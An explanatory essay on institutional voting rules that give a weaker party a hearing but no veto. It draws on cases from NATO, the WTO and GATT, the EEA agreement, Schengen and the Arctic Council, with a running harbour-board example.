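# Decision rules that give a weaker party a voice but not a veto

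## What it means to have a voice but not a veto

A joint body is a standing council or board in which separate parties discuss or decide matters that concern them all, such as a treaty council, a river commission or the board of a shared research project. The parties are often very unequal, and only the stronger one could act alone without unacceptable losses. Some joint bodies have rules that guarantee the weaker party a hearing, and sometimes much more, but still let the stronger party go ahead in the end.

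The usual shorthand for this is "a voice not a veto". Lunn (2013), in *The NATO Russia Council*, reports that the phrase was used to sum up Russia's place in the council that Russia and NATO, the Western military alliance, set up in 1997. Lunn adds that Russia was hardly heard, because the NATO members arrived with a common position that Russia had no part in forming.

A party that could act alone may still choose to share control with others. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, gives the example of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The United States could have built a communications satellite system by itself, but it traded away some control for the good publicity of an international venture. A stronger party can also benefit from listening when doing so doesn't change its decision. In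 an economic experiment that *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers* describes, people who could state their opinion before a decision treated the decider more kindly afterwards, whatever the decision was. This gives a weaker party some reason to be wary when a stronger one offers to listen.

The stronger party usually won't accept a rule that lets the weaker one stop it, and it can refuse to join. That seems to have happened at the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining. Forethought's tentative account is that the United States did not join because the members would not agree to weighted voting, in which some members' votes count for more.

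A weaker party risks having to live with decisions it had no part in. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes this risk for countries that depend on AI controlled by American or Chinese companies. Their dependence exposes their economies, politics and security to choices that others make, and they cannot match the United States or China across the whole technology. A country in that position gains little from being heard only as a courtesy, and wants some assurance that speaking up will sometimes change the outcome.

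Each of the standard voting rules satisfies one side and disadvantages the other. In the decades after the Second World War, according to Forethought, about 45 per cent of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35 per cent required unanimity and 20 per cent weighted their votes. Unanimity makes it safe for a weak state to join, but decisions are slow or never made. Majority voting is quicker, but a state that expects to lose the votes has less reason to join. Weighted voting attracts powerful states but leaves the others more exposed. Rules that give a weaker party a voice but not a veto are attempts at a compromise between these.

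### The terms, on a harbour board

Suppose a harbour board has three members: a port company that owns the quays, a ferry line, and a fishing cooperative with a dozen boats. The port company is the stronger party and the cooperative is the weaker one. The board must decide when to dredge the channel, and the port company wants to do it in spring, when the cooperative's boats are busiest.

A party has a voice if it is guaranteed a chance to raise matters and be heard before a decision is final. The cooperative has a voice, for example, if the board must listen to its case against spring dredging before setting the dates. A veto is the power to stop a decision for good, on one's own, by refusing to agree. If nobody may ever dredge in spring without the cooperative's consent, it has a veto.

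Under consensus, a decision passes without a vote if no member formally objects. If the chair reads out the dates and the cooperative complains but doesn't formally object, the dates stand. Unanimity requires every member to vote in favour, although some rules disregard abstentions. Where they don't, the cooperative could block the same dates just by abstaining.

People often confuse consensus with unanimity, but a decision can have either without the other. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) give an example of each in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. In July 2025 the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs of a UN report on the security of information technology but still let the report pass by consensus. In 2018 a UN conference on small arms adopted its final document by 98 votes to none, but this was not consensus in the strict sense, because members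 had first voted on disputed paragraphs about ammunition. The World Trade Organization (WTO) definition of consensus, which Van den Bossche quotes in *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making*, counts only objections from members present at the meeting, so an absent member cannot block a decision.

Agenda control is the power to decide which matters and proposals come up. If the port company alone writes the meeting papers, the board may choose between April and May without ever discussing November. The fallback is what happens if the joint body reaches no decision. On this board, last year's dredging dates apply again. An outside option is what a party can get by acting without the joint body. The port company can hire a dredger itself, while the cooperative can only move its boats to a worse harbour down the coast.

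### Five steps in a joint decision

Every decision a joint body makes goes through five steps, and a rule can help the weaker party at one step while another rule cancels that help.

1. Someone puts an item on the agenda, usually with a proposal attached.
2. Some or all of the members get a hearing, ideally before the others have fixed their positions.
3. A rule settles what counts as agreement.
4. A rule, or the lack of one, settles what happens without agreement.
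5. Members may or may not be free to act outside the body.

Every WTO member formally has the same right to object, but *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), a study of bargaining in the WTO and its predecessor, found that the United States and the European Community dominated agenda setting. It suggests that one reason powerful states tolerate the consensus rule is that the process gives them information about what others will accept, which they use when they write proposals. Weaker members therefore have a voice, but part of the benefit goes to whoever drafts the next text. Bargaining models can quantify how much the drafter gains.

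The fallback matters just as much, but it protects the majority very little if members are unwilling to use it, and that can be hard to tell from the written rules. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked forum in Geneva for negotiating arms treaties, works by consensus and has no fallback vote. Ebo and Prizeman note that it has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. The conferences that review the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons do have a fallback vote. Once the president judges that members have exhausted all efforts at consensus, and after a 48-hour pause, a two-thirds majority may decide, provided it includes a majority of the states taking part. Nobody has defined what exhausting all efforts means, and the conferences have never used the vote to adopt a decision. In 2022 Russia broke consensus on the last day over wording on Ukraine, and the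 conference ended without a substantive outcome. The prevailing view among the members was that an outcome without consensus would be politically weak.

The mechanisms that try to give a weaker party a voice without a veto each work on one or two of the steps.

| Mechanism | What it does | Step it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking rights | Give the weaker party a seat and the floor, without a vote | Who gets a hearing |
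| Consensus | Lets a decision pass unless a member formally objects | What counts as agreement |
| Item removal | Lets one side take a matter out of the joint body and decide it elsewhere | The agenda, and action outside |
| Delay | Holds up a contested decision for a set time | What happens without agreement |
| Duty to answer | Obliges the stronger party to respond to an objection | Who gets a hearing, and what the hearing demands of the other side |
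| Override | Sets a procedure for overruling an objection | What happens without agreement |
| Weighted votes | Give members unequal votes, sometimes with a threshold the stronger party cannot reach alone | What counts as agreement |
| Stored votes | Let a member save votes on one item and spend them on another | What counts as agreement, over a run of decisions |
| Shared-out vetoes | Spread a limited number of blocks among the members | What counts as agreement |

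### Blocking the body and blocking the other members

In the harbour example, if the board works by consensus and the cooperative objects to spring dredging, the board can't make a new decision. But dredging could still go ahead in April if the port company may hire a dredger on its own account. A member can therefore have the power to stop the joint body from deciding without having the power to stop the other members from acting. People call both powers a veto, which causes a good deal of confusion. Strictly, only the power to stop the others from acting is a veto.

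The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, shows that a veto in one body may not stop a proposal if its supporters can take it to another. States negotiated the treaty under a consensus rule. As Ebo and Prizeman recount, Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected at the final conference in March 2013. Some delegations wanted to treat overwhelming support as consensus, but the president ruled that three objections meant there was none. The supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by vote, and the Assembly adopted it on 2 April by 154 to 3. The objectors could still stay out of the treaty, but they could have done that without a veto.

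Similarly, in 1996 Australia took the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament to the General Assembly. Russia accepted this but insisted that it set no precedent, and Australia said much the same. Their caution makes sense, since a state that bypasses another's objection may later want its own to count.

In other cases the other parties can get round an objection, but what they end up with is worth less. At the WTO, a group of 66 members asked in February 2025 to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the organisation's rulebook. South Africa, Türkiye and a few others blocked the request, as Van den Bossche relates. In March 2026 the 66, which account for about 70 per cent of world trade, adopted a pathway for bringing the agreement into force among themselves, according to a joint statement published by DFAT (2026), Australia's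 foreign ministry. By June 2026, eTrade for all (2026), a partnership on digital trade, put the number intending to apply it at 67. They were still trying to get it into the WTO's legal framework, so the objectors had denied them something they wanted.

The member blocking a decision can also be the strongest one. After the United States refused to let the WTO fill vacancies on its appeals court, around 60 members set up their own appeal arrangement, which IDOS's *After Yaoundé* describes as a way around a permanently closed path. The arrangement helps those members in disputes with one another, but not in disputes with the United States.

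Objecting can even make the result worse for the objector. At a European Union summit in March 2025, Hungary would not accept the proposed text on Ukraine. Euronews (2025) reported that the other 26 leaders issued a more ambitious text without Hungary, rather than weakening the text until it agreed. Slovakia also had reservations but joined the 26, and got a brief reference to its gas dispute with Ukraine. According to European Council (2026) minutes of a summit a year later, 25 leaders firmly supported the text on Ukraine, so the practice of going ahead without the objectors had evidently continued.

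But the same union also makes some decisions in which the other members cannot bypass one member's refusal. In early 2026 its members wanted to lend Ukraine €90 billion, which took three laws. They could pass the loan itself through enhanced cooperation, a procedure in which some EU states go ahead without the rest. But the law that let the EU budget guarantee the loan needed unanimity among the governments, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. Hungary refused, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Council of the EU approves two acts for €90bn Ukraine loan* (2026) reported that only the other two laws went through on 24 February, the day planned for all three. The governments later adopted the third, as EEAS's *Council finalises €90 billion support loan to Ukraine* records. Until then Hungary could hold up a law the loan needed, whereas a year earlier it could only keep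 its own name off a statement.

A lawful way around an objection is also not enough if the decision needs something that only the objector has. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, at a conference whose rules allowed votes so that no state could block it. No nuclear-armed state took part. France, which has nuclear weapons, complained that the treaty would not lead to the dismantling of a single one, which is hard to dispute, at least in the short run. Supporters had other aims too, including putting pressure on the nuclear-armed states, but they could not make those states give up their weapons by outvoting them. A stronger party often has this kind of hold over a decision without any formal right to refuse. A weaker party occasionally has it too, for example if the dredger cannot work until the cooperative moves its moorings.

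This is why the agreement rule alone shows little about who has power. For example, the NATO-Russia Council of 2002 took all its decisions by consensus, but the Arms Control Association's *NATO, Russia Create New Joint Council* reported that both sides remained free to act on their own.

### Three tests of influence

Three tests help show how much a rule gives the weaker party: whether that party changes outcomes, whether it can stall them, and whether it stays in the joint body.

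One can test whether a voice changes outcomes by comparing what the stronger party originally wanted with the final result. Slovakia's line about gas barely passes this test, because a sentence in a summit text is far from a change of policy. The comparison can understate the weaker party's influence. A port company that expects the cooperative to object to spring may propose early summer from the start, and the minutes will then show that the cooperative never won an argument. An objector can also get too much credit, since Ebo and Prizeman point out that states sometimes hide behind the one delegation that breaks consensus when several of them quietly wanted the same result.

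Stalling is easier to observe, provided one specifies what has stopped and for how long. The three objectors to the Arms Trade Treaty delayed its adoption only until early April. A single state's opposition can help keep the Conference on Disarmament idle for years. A party may stall very effectively and gain nothing else, because the others tire of waiting and leave it out, or because it never needed delay. But stalling is almost as good as winning when the fallback suits the weaker party, as last year's dredging dates might.

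Staying is the hardest of the three to interpret. A party that leaves has shown that it prefers its outside option, however poor, but one that stays may sometimes be getting its way or may have no better alternative. Hungary was still taking part in 2026 after the others went ahead without it in 2025, but EU membership brings it much besides a say on Ukraine. The experiment on voice suggests that being heard may also make people better disposed to the decider even when it gets them nothing. Its subjects were individuals facing an impartial authority, though, and a government or company bargaining with a rival may be harder to placate. A weaker party's continued participation is therefore weak evidence of influence unless some outcomes have also moved in its direction.

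## Seats that carry a right to speak but no vote

The simplest way to give a weaker party a voice is to give it a seat but no vote. On the harbour board, the fishing cooperative would attend every meeting and argue against spring dredging, but the port company and the ferry line would decide. Two arrangements of this kind have run for about thirty years. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein help prepare European Union laws that they can't vote on but usually have to apply, and indigenous organisations sit on the Arctic Council with the states that make its decisions.

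### How an EU law reaches Norway

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are outside the EU but take part in much of its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). In return, they adopt the EU laws that govern it. They have no vote on these laws, but the *Agreement on the European Economic Area* gives them a series of hearings instead.

As soon as the European Commission, the EU's executive, starts drafting a law in a field covered by the EEA Agreement, it must informally ask experts from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway for advice, just as it asks experts from the member states. It sends the finished proposal to the member governments, with a copy to the three states. Any party can then call for a discussion in the EEA Joint Committee, where the EU and the three states meet, and can do so again at "significant moments" until the governments decide.

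The European Commission has around 600 expert groups. According to *Norge og EØS* (2024), the Norwegian government's official review of the EEA Agreement, Norway takes part in about 300 of them, and Iceland and Liechtenstein in 175 to 200. Their experts join the discussion like everyone else but normally leave if the group is going to vote.

Once the proposal reaches the member governments and the European Parliament, the three states can do little except send written comments. They have sent more of these over the past decade, though the review's committee found it hard to judge how much attention the comments receive. According to the committee, nobody at the table asks what Norway thinks when 27 governments are looking for a compromise they can all accept. A Norwegian suggestion has little chance unless enough member states want the same thing.

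A dispute over eggs went through all these stages. In 2022 the Commission proposed moving its 28-day shelf-life limit for eggs into hygiene rules that the EEA agreement covers, citing the risk of salmonella. Norway doesn't have the same salmonella problem and allows a longer shelf life. Its food safety authority argued the case repeatedly in an expert group, two ministers wrote to the responsible commissioner, and Norwegians sent about 60 per cent of the 35 responses to a public consultation. The EU adopted the change anyway in December 2022. Norway then tried to get special wording on eggs from the Joint Committee.

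The three states have more than a voice in that committee. An EU law does not bind them until the committee adds it to the EEA agreement. This requires the consent of the EU and of the three states acting jointly, so any one of the three can refuse. Their refusal, which Norwegians often call a veto, only keeps the law out of the agreement, and the EU can still apply it to its own members.

If the parties fail to agree, the agreement gives the committee six months, or until the law takes effect in the EU if that is later, to find another solution, such as accepting that the states' existing rules are equivalent. If it finds none, the part of the agreement that the new law directly affects is provisionally suspended six months after that deadline, unless the committee decides otherwise. Because the EU must consent to any such decision, it can in effect choose whether a refusal leads to suspension.

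### Why the three states seldom refuse

Norway has openly refused a law once, in 2011, when it turned down an EU directive that would have ended its postal service's monopoly on letters under 50 grams. NewsInEnglish.no (2011) reported that the prime minister and foreign minister had wanted to accept the directive but could not persuade their own party. EU officials at first noted Norway's position and, according to NewsInEnglish.no, invited more dialogue. In 2012 the EU side said it would have to consider a suspension, but it never started the procedure. After the 2013 election, a new Norwegian government was willing to accept the directive. Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard* dates the directive's proper entry into Norwegian law to 2016, six years after the deadline. The refusal therefore delayed the directive by several years with no obvious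 penalty for Norway.

One reason Norway has not tried again is that it and the EU want similar things in most areas, so serious conflicts are rare. But when a conflict does arise, a Norwegian government can't know the consequences of refusing in advance, because the two sides may disagree about how much of the agreement a new law "directly affects" and have no common court to settle the question. Norway has a lot to lose if the EU reads those words broadly. Civita's *Hvorfor bør Norge søke medlemskap i EU* (2024), a think-tank paper on why Norway should apply for EU membership, puts Norwegian exports to the EU in 2022 at 405 billion kroner, excluding oil and gas.

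The EU can also respond outside the procedure. When talks with Switzerland on a broader agreement stalled, the EU stopped updating their existing agreement on medical devices, which made it harder for Swiss exporters to reach the EU market. According to the Norwegian government's review, any open refusal is likely to bring some retaliation, at least over laws that some EU members voted against and then had to accept. Those members have little reason to exempt an outsider from a rule they have to follow.

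Delaying a law is usually safer than refusing it. A law on bank deposit guarantees was still outside the agreement in 2024, fifteen years after the EU passed its first version, although Norway had never formally rejected it. The EU has begun the suspension procedure a few times over delays, first in 2002 over a money-laundering law, but has never completed it.

The consequences of delay are getting worse, though. Euractiv reports that the backlog of EU acts waiting to enter the agreement grew from 506 in 2014 to a record 671 in 2026. Much of this may be due to the number of new acts rather than resistance, since the three states' trade association counted 807 in 2025, up from 300 to 400 a year a decade earlier. The Commission still regards the backlog as a breach of the agreement. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *EU øker presset på Norge*, unnamed sources in Brussels say the EU refuses when Norway asks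 to cooperate in new areas. Norway has been trying for years to join the EU's health union and its satellite cooperation.

### The higher price of refusal in Schengen

Norway and Iceland have a separate agreement on Schengen, the area of passport-free travel, with a much harsher fallback. Under this agreement with the Council of the European Union (1999), they meet the EU governments and the Commission in a Mixed Committee. At ministerial level, the EU side and the two countries alternate as chair every six months. Norway and Iceland can explain their problems and make suggestions, and the committee must ensure that their concerns are "duly considered", which is weaker than a duty to answer them. The European Commission (2009) described the countries associated with Schengen as taking part in "decision-shaping but not in decision-taking".

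After the EU adopts a Schengen measure, Norway and Iceland each have thirty days to say whether they accept it. Either can refuse, but if it does, or doesn't reply in time, the whole Schengen agreement ends for that country unless the Mixed Committee decides otherwise within ninety days. The termination takes effect three months later. A government that dislikes a single rule on border checks therefore has to weigh refusing it against the risk of leaving Schengen about six months later.

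The drafters could have attached a milder consequence to refusal. While the EU was preparing another agreement with the same two countries, on police cooperation, a note from the Council of the European Union raised the possibility that refusing rules would end the agreement only if those rules concerned data exchange. Refusing rules on major events or the prevention of terrorism need not end it. A weaker party could then say no on some subjects without risking the whole agreement.

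### Indigenous organisations on the Arctic Council

The Arctic Council has eight member states, all with Arctic territory, and deals mainly with the environment and sustainable development. About half a million of the region's four million people are indigenous. The Council's founding declaration (Arctic Council, 1996) created the category of Permanent Participant for organisations that represent them. Each organisation must represent either one people living in several Arctic states or several peoples living in a single Arctic state, and the Council decides which organisations qualify. Three organisations held the status at the start, and six do now. Their number must stay below the number of member states, so only one more can be admitted.

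The Arctic Council's declaration provides for the "active participation and full consultation" of Indigenous organizations. But the Council decides by consensus of its members, and only states are members, so the Inuit Circumpolar Council, for instance, can argue against a proposal but can't block it. The states also added a footnote to the declaration specifying that the word "peoples" implied no rights under international law.

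The procedure leaves few traces, so it is hard to tell how often these organisations have changed or stopped a decision. If a state takes up an Inuit objection, the record may show only the state's position. If the drafters drop a sentence to satisfy the Saami Council, the final text won't show the deletion. States would probably find it embarrassing to adopt a text that all six organisations opposed, so the six could have something close to a veto when they agree with each other and the states mind the embarrassment enough.

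The states' actions outside the Council are easier to see. After Russia planted a flag on the seabed at the North Pole, the five states with Arctic coasts met to agree on how to govern the region. The Nome Nugget's *The Table Is Ours* reports that they left out indigenous representatives, whose seats on the Arctic Council didn't help because the states could meet elsewhere. The president of the Inuit Circumpolar Council's Alaskan branch also says the United States did not meaningfully include the organization in its 2022 Arctic strategy. EIN Presswire's *The Arctic This Week Take Five* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which states grant consultation rights on the Council but don't match them in policymaking at home.

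Greenland, where most people are Inuit, has gained a stronger position by acting through Denmark, a member state of the Arctic Council. Ophaug (2026), in *Greenland reflects on 30 years shaping Arctic cooperation*, traces Greenland's path from signing the declaration in 1996 to chairing the Council on Denmark's behalf, under Greenland's own foreign minister. A minority that can speak through a member's delegation may do better than one with a separate seat and no vote, as long as the member is willing to share its role.

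### Whether it helps to be there early

Supporters of these seats argue that being present while a text can still be changed gives a party influence. The Norwegian government takes this view in its 2012–13 white paper, *Norway’s options within the framework of its agreements with the EU*, saying that it is usually more effective to persuade EU bodies before they adopt a law than to negotiate adaptations afterwards.

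Late access achieves little. According to the 2024 review, Norway has very limited chances of winning special terms in the Joint Committee. The exceptions mostly reflect size or geography. For example, Liechtenstein will stay outside the EU's carbon border levy when the levy extends to Norway and Iceland in January 2027 (SteelOrbis, *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from January 2027*, 2026). Norway's own parliament also gets its say too late. Its Europe committee receives a list of laws shortly before the Joint Committee takes them up, when the negotiations are over, and its members rarely comment. A parliamentary working group wants parliament to discuss laws while Norway can still influence them. Russia had a similar complaint about its consultations with NATO after 1997.

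This evidence shows that early access works better than late access, but not that it achieves very much. Norwegian officials who have done this work think Norway has a good chance of influencing EU rules if it picks its priorities early and argues them well. They are judging their own efforts, though, and the effect is hard to demonstrate, according to the Norwegian government's review. Some successes probably stay hidden, because a country that gets its way in Brussels may be wise not to advertise it. According to a much less hopeful official review in 2012, early lobbying was rather marginal compared with what Norway could gain later by using the flexibility in EU rules when writing them into its own law.

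The egg case fits the less hopeful view. Norway was early and persistent, but its request mattered mainly to Norway. Early access seems more likely to succeed on technical details, where one expert can persuade another, and on positions that some member states already share. It also helps less than it used to, because EU leaders and the European Parliament now start more initiatives themselves, and these sometimes skip the expert groups. Even when the groups are involved, the governments and the Parliament may rewrite the text afterwards.

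Using early access takes people and money. Norway's mission to the EU is its largest, with over fifty staff, yet Norway has sometimes sent its official position after the EU had adopted the law. Norwegian experts get few instructions before meetings, and they tend to see themselves as independent specialists rather than as Norway's representatives. Finans Norge, the finance industry's association, warns that opportunities for early access may shrink if Norway doesn't use them. An indigenous organisation with a small office is likely to find all this harder. The Arctic Council's founding declaration continued an existing secretariat for indigenous peoples, but its only provision on money was for the Council to regularly review the financing of its programmes and structures.

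### Legitimacy without power

Critics object that a seat without a vote mainly benefits the stronger party, which can claim to have consulted everyone affected. Civita cites the main conclusion of the 2012 review, that Norway is inside the EU when laws have to be followed but outside when politicians debate and vote on them. The experiment on voice partly supports the critics, because the decider gained goodwill just by granting a hearing.

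The reply is to compare the seat with what the weaker party would have without it. This works fairly well for Norway and Iceland, which could try to exchange the seat for a vote by joining the EU, but whose voters have chosen not to. Norwegians voted against membership in 1994. In a 2019 survey, most of them thought the EEA agreement left Norway more freedom of action than membership would, and they were split on whether membership would bring more influence. Icelandic voters rejected further membership talks in August 2026, and their prime minister concluded that most of the country was satisfied with the status quo. Voters in both countries may still be mistaken about how much influence they have.

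Indigenous organisations have no such alternative, because only states can become members of the Arctic Council. They can have a seat without a vote or no seat, and the states set both options. The Inuit Circumpolar Council has kept its seat but does not rely on it. After the five coastal states met without it, the organisation held its own summit and issued a declaration on Arctic sovereignty in April 2009. In April 2026 its Alaskan branch published its own Arctic strategy. EIN Presswire argues that national Arctic policies will lack legitimacy unless indigenous peoples take part from the outset. If that is right, the organisations have some bargaining power, because they could withdraw and deprive those policies of legitimacy. But they would then lose their early access, so the threat would be hard to use more than once.

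## Consensus: how it is reached and whom it favours

An indigenous organisation on the Arctic Council can argue against a proposal but cannot block it. Under consensus, any member can block a proposal, so the smallest formally has as much power as the largest. If the harbour board worked this way, the fishing cooperative could stop it from adopting the spring dredging dates by objecting at the meeting. But members do most of their bargaining before the meeting, and by then a small member may have good reasons to keep quiet.

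### From draft to decision at NATO

NATO's founding treaty requires unanimous agreement to invite a new member but contains no rule for other decisions. The members have developed their own routine, which Michel (2006) describes in *NATO Decisionmaking*.

Consensus at NATO starts with a draft, which can come from a member government, NATO's staff or the secretary general, who chairs the main council. The drafters usually consult the members first, in their capitals, at their missions to NATO and in committees, to learn who would object and change the wording before any government has taken a public position. The secretary general also talks privately with ambassadors, alone or in small groups, but cannot overrule anyone. If the secretary general even seems to try, members who have no problem with the text may object to protect their right to object later.

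Ambassadors often need instructions from home before they can agree. The chair may then send the draft round under a silence procedure, under which it passes unless a member objects in writing by a deadline. An objection normally sends the draft back for more work. NATO doesn't usually reveal which member objected, although the name sometimes leaks, occasionally from the objecting government.

A government that does nothing is therefore counted as agreeing. NATO makes thousands of decisions a year, so a small delegation could easily miss a draft it would have opposed, or decide that a particular draft isn't worth contesting.

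Staying silent also does a government less political damage at home than voting in favour. When NATO was deciding in 1999 whether to bomb Yugoslavia over Kosovo, polls showed that about 95 per cent of Greeks opposed it. The Greek government did not break silence, and Greece stayed out of the combat. Michel thinks that if ambassadors had had to raise their hands, the government would probably have voted against, and one or two other reluctant members might have followed. Gould (2016) argues more generally that democratic governments like this opacity because it lets them strike international bargains in secret.

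Members can also stand aside openly. NATO takes no formal votes, so its members cannot formally abstain, but in the 1980s the Danish parliament repeatedly made its government add footnotes to NATO statements on nuclear missiles to record Denmark's disagreement. The EU has a formal procedure for standing aside in foreign policy, called constructive abstention. A government that uses it need not apply the decision but accepts that the decision commits the union. The decision fails if the governments abstaining in this way represent at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the EU's population.

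A member that stands aside gives up its power to block the decision, and in return it doesn't have to take part or share the blame. This can suit a weaker party that mainly fears being made to take part. It doesn't help a party that the decision will affect anyway, such as a cooperative whose boats can't get out while the dredger is in the channel.

Once NATO's members had agreed to the Kosovo campaign, they had less control over it. The council often bypassed its own committees and usually decided within 48 hours. It also authorised Javier Solana, then secretary general, to start, suspend or end the first phase of air strikes. When members disagreed about targets, those directly involved generally settled the matter among themselves outside NATO. A member with no aircraft in the campaign presumably had little say in those conversations.

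If a member won't give way, the others can sometimes move the decision to a body on which that member has no seat. In February 2003, with an American-led invasion of Iraq approaching, Turkey asked NATO to plan for its defence. Belgium, France and Germany, which had argued that such planning would signal that NATO accepted the war, formally objected. After several days Belgium and Germany agreed to move the request to the Defence Planning Committee, on which France had no seat because it had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. The committee approved the planning on 16 February, about three weeks after the United States had first suggested it. This committee also worked by consensus, so the move succeeded only because Belgium and Germany had relented.

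Some American senators were so angry that they wanted to abolish the consensus rule. But NATO could change the rule only by consensus, as Michel (2003) had pointed out in an earlier version of the paper.

### Consensus minus one

Some bodies keep consensus but disregard the objection of the state under discussion. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), now the OSCE, adopted such a rule in Prague in January 1992. If a state clearly and seriously violated its commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and did nothing to correct this, the others could act without its consent. They could only make political declarations or take other political steps outside that state's territory.

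The members used the rule against Yugoslavia the same year, during the war in Bosnia, and in July they shut it out of their meetings until 2000. While excluded, Yugoslavia refused to extend the stay of CSCE monitors in Kosovo and two other regions, and the monitors had to leave in 1993. The members still needed Yugoslavia's agreement to work on its territory, even though they could exclude it from meetings without its consent.

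This rule could help a weaker member, since a powerful state can't block criticism of its own conduct. But the rule removes only that state's objection, so a loyal ally among the members can still block the criticism, and powerful states usually have at least one.

### Reversed consensus at the WTO

The WTO reversed the consensus rule for trade disputes. Under its predecessor, GATT (the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and the loose organisation that grew up around it), a panel's ruling took effect only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing country, as a member, could block the ruling against itself. Since 1995 a ruling has stood unless every member present agrees to reject it. Adoption is almost automatic because the winning country would have to agree to the rejection.

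This is a big improvement for a small country that wins a case against a large one, although the large one may still fail to comply. The usual remedy is for the winner to restrict imports from the loser, and losing a small market does little harm to a large economy.

The reversal also covers only some decisions, and the United States has used the ordinary consensus rule on others to avoid its effects. In 2021 Venezuela asked for a panel on American trade restrictions, which the United States could not have prevented under reversed consensus. According to Van den Bossche, it instead blocked the adoption of the meeting's agenda, so the request never came up. The United States has also used ordinary consensus to keep the WTO's appeals court without judges. By April 2025 other members had proposed 86 times to start appointing them, most recently with the support of 130 members, and the United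 States had refused every time. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal to this court, and the ruling then does not become final unless both sides have agreed on another form of appeal.

### Who writes the text

GATT adopted consensus partly to protect its stronger members. Each country had one vote, so when developing countries joined in large numbers from the late 1950s, together they could have outvoted the industrial ones. American officials considered weighted votes but thought the members would never agree on a formula. During the Cold War they also didn't want to drive developing countries away. From 1959 GATT made nearly all its decisions by consensus, except those on new members and exemptions. Richard Steinberg tells this history in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, his study of trade bargaining, which also describes American and European control of the agenda.

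Powerful states had already accepted equal rights once they liked the text. Kaya (2015) finds this in the plans for the International Trade Organization, a post-war body that never came into being. Its drafters returned to their original proposal of equal votes when the draft contained what they most wanted.

The United States and the European Community, the EU's forerunner, kept a rule that let any small country block binding trade law. According to Steinberg, they did so because the rule did not stop them from getting most of what they wanted. He calls the process "invisible weighting", in which every country had the same right to object but some had much more power to make others agree.

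Most important texts started in Washington or Brussels. The Americans and Europeans discussed them with each other, then with other rich countries, and finally in the "Green Room", a meeting of 20 to 35 delegations chosen to be roughly representative. The full membership usually accepted the result with few or no changes. Weaker countries could put forward ideas, but they rarely tabled a draft text, and powerful countries often blocked their proposals in the working groups. A shortage of staff weakened them further. Midway through the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994, the news service SUNS (1990) reported that even the major Third World countries couldn't send people to all the meetings.

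Market size then gave the drafters bargaining power over other countries. A given amount of trade is a larger share of a small economy than of a large one, so a small country gains more from access to a large market and loses more if that access is withdrawn. In 1994 the United States and the European Community together took about 40 per cent of the world's goods imports.

Consensus gave the drafters information that helped them use this power. When a large country circulated a trial text, any member that disliked it had to say so, since the others might later treat its silence as acceptance. The drafters learned what each country would fight over and could write a package that went as far as possible without provoking a refusal. A country that kept its wishes to itself risked a package that ignored them. With weighted votes, the large countries would have had less need to find out what the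 others wanted.

Weaker countries therefore influenced the text, at least enough to make it acceptable to them. How much this helped them depended on what they could expect if they refused it.

### Raising the cost of refusal in the Uruguay Round

In this round the United States wanted every country to accept new agreements on intellectual property, investment and services. Most developing countries had said from the start that they wouldn't sign them. They had little reason to sign, because if they refused they would still be covered by the old GATT, which obliged the United States and the European Community to give them the best terms they gave any other member.

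In 1990 American negotiators devised a plan that some of them called "the power play". The round would create a new organisation, the WTO, and a country could join only by accepting all the main agreements. The United States and the European Community would join and then withdraw from the old GATT, ending their obligations to any country that stayed in it. The Europeans agreed to back the plan that October. Arthur Dunkel, the head of GATT, put it in the draft final agreement of December 1991, and it stayed there until the negotiations ended.

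This worked without any change to the consensus rule. Any developing country could still refuse, but its fallback had become much worse because it would lose its guaranteed terms in the world's two largest markets.

The developing countries signed, though Steinberg judges that most of them "got little and gave up a lot". They took on obligations they had long opposed, while rich countries postponed most of the promised opening of their textile markets and the United States kept tariffs of around 15 per cent on some textiles.

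The evidence for the plan is strong because it comes from American government memoranda of 1989 and 1990 and interviews with people who carried it out. It is harder to know how many countries would have signed anyway. Steinberg doesn't deny that developing countries benefit from freer trade, but measures the result mainly against those countries' own aims and complaints.

The same two powers had switched forums before. In the early 1980s they could not get the majority they needed at the World Intellectual Property Organization for stronger patent and copyright rules, so they took the subject to GATT.

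### Weaker states that did block

Steinberg's own history includes cases where weaker countries used consensus well, mostly at the start of negotiations. Before each of the five trade rounds from the Dillon Round, which began in 1960, to the Doha Round of 2001, developing countries held out until the agenda included their demands for special treatment. Before the Kennedy Round, for example, GATT's members set up a committee on tariff cuts in November 1961 and let existing committees continue their work on agriculture and on trade preferences for poorer countries. None made progress over the next year, and the preferences committee was deadlocked. The talks moved only when the United States accepted that the negotiation had to include these preferences.

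The large countries gave up little by conceding a place on the agenda, though. They knew that most of the hard bargaining was still to come, and many of the developing countries' proposals never got out of committee. Negotiators also agree more easily on a vague text. *The Road from GATT to MTO* (Patterson and Patterson, 1994) describes a hope in GATT bargaining that differences hidden by the wording would never matter or could be settled in later talks.

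The end of the Tokyo Round in 1979 is better evidence that the strong do not always win. Developing countries argued that new codes on subsidies and on dumping (selling exports unfairly cheaply) needed their consensus, because GATT's staff could not administer the codes without it. They used this argument to obtain all the rights in the codes without having to accept the duties. By late 1990, only thirteen of more than 75 developing members had signed the subsidies code.

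Some American trade officials wanted to threaten a separate agreement among industrial countries, which would probably have broken this resistance. The State Department stopped them because it didn't want to alienate developing countries during the Cold War. So the weaker side won partly because the stronger one chose not to use this threat. Even then, Congress did not fully honour the bargain, and the United States had to compensate India and several other countries.

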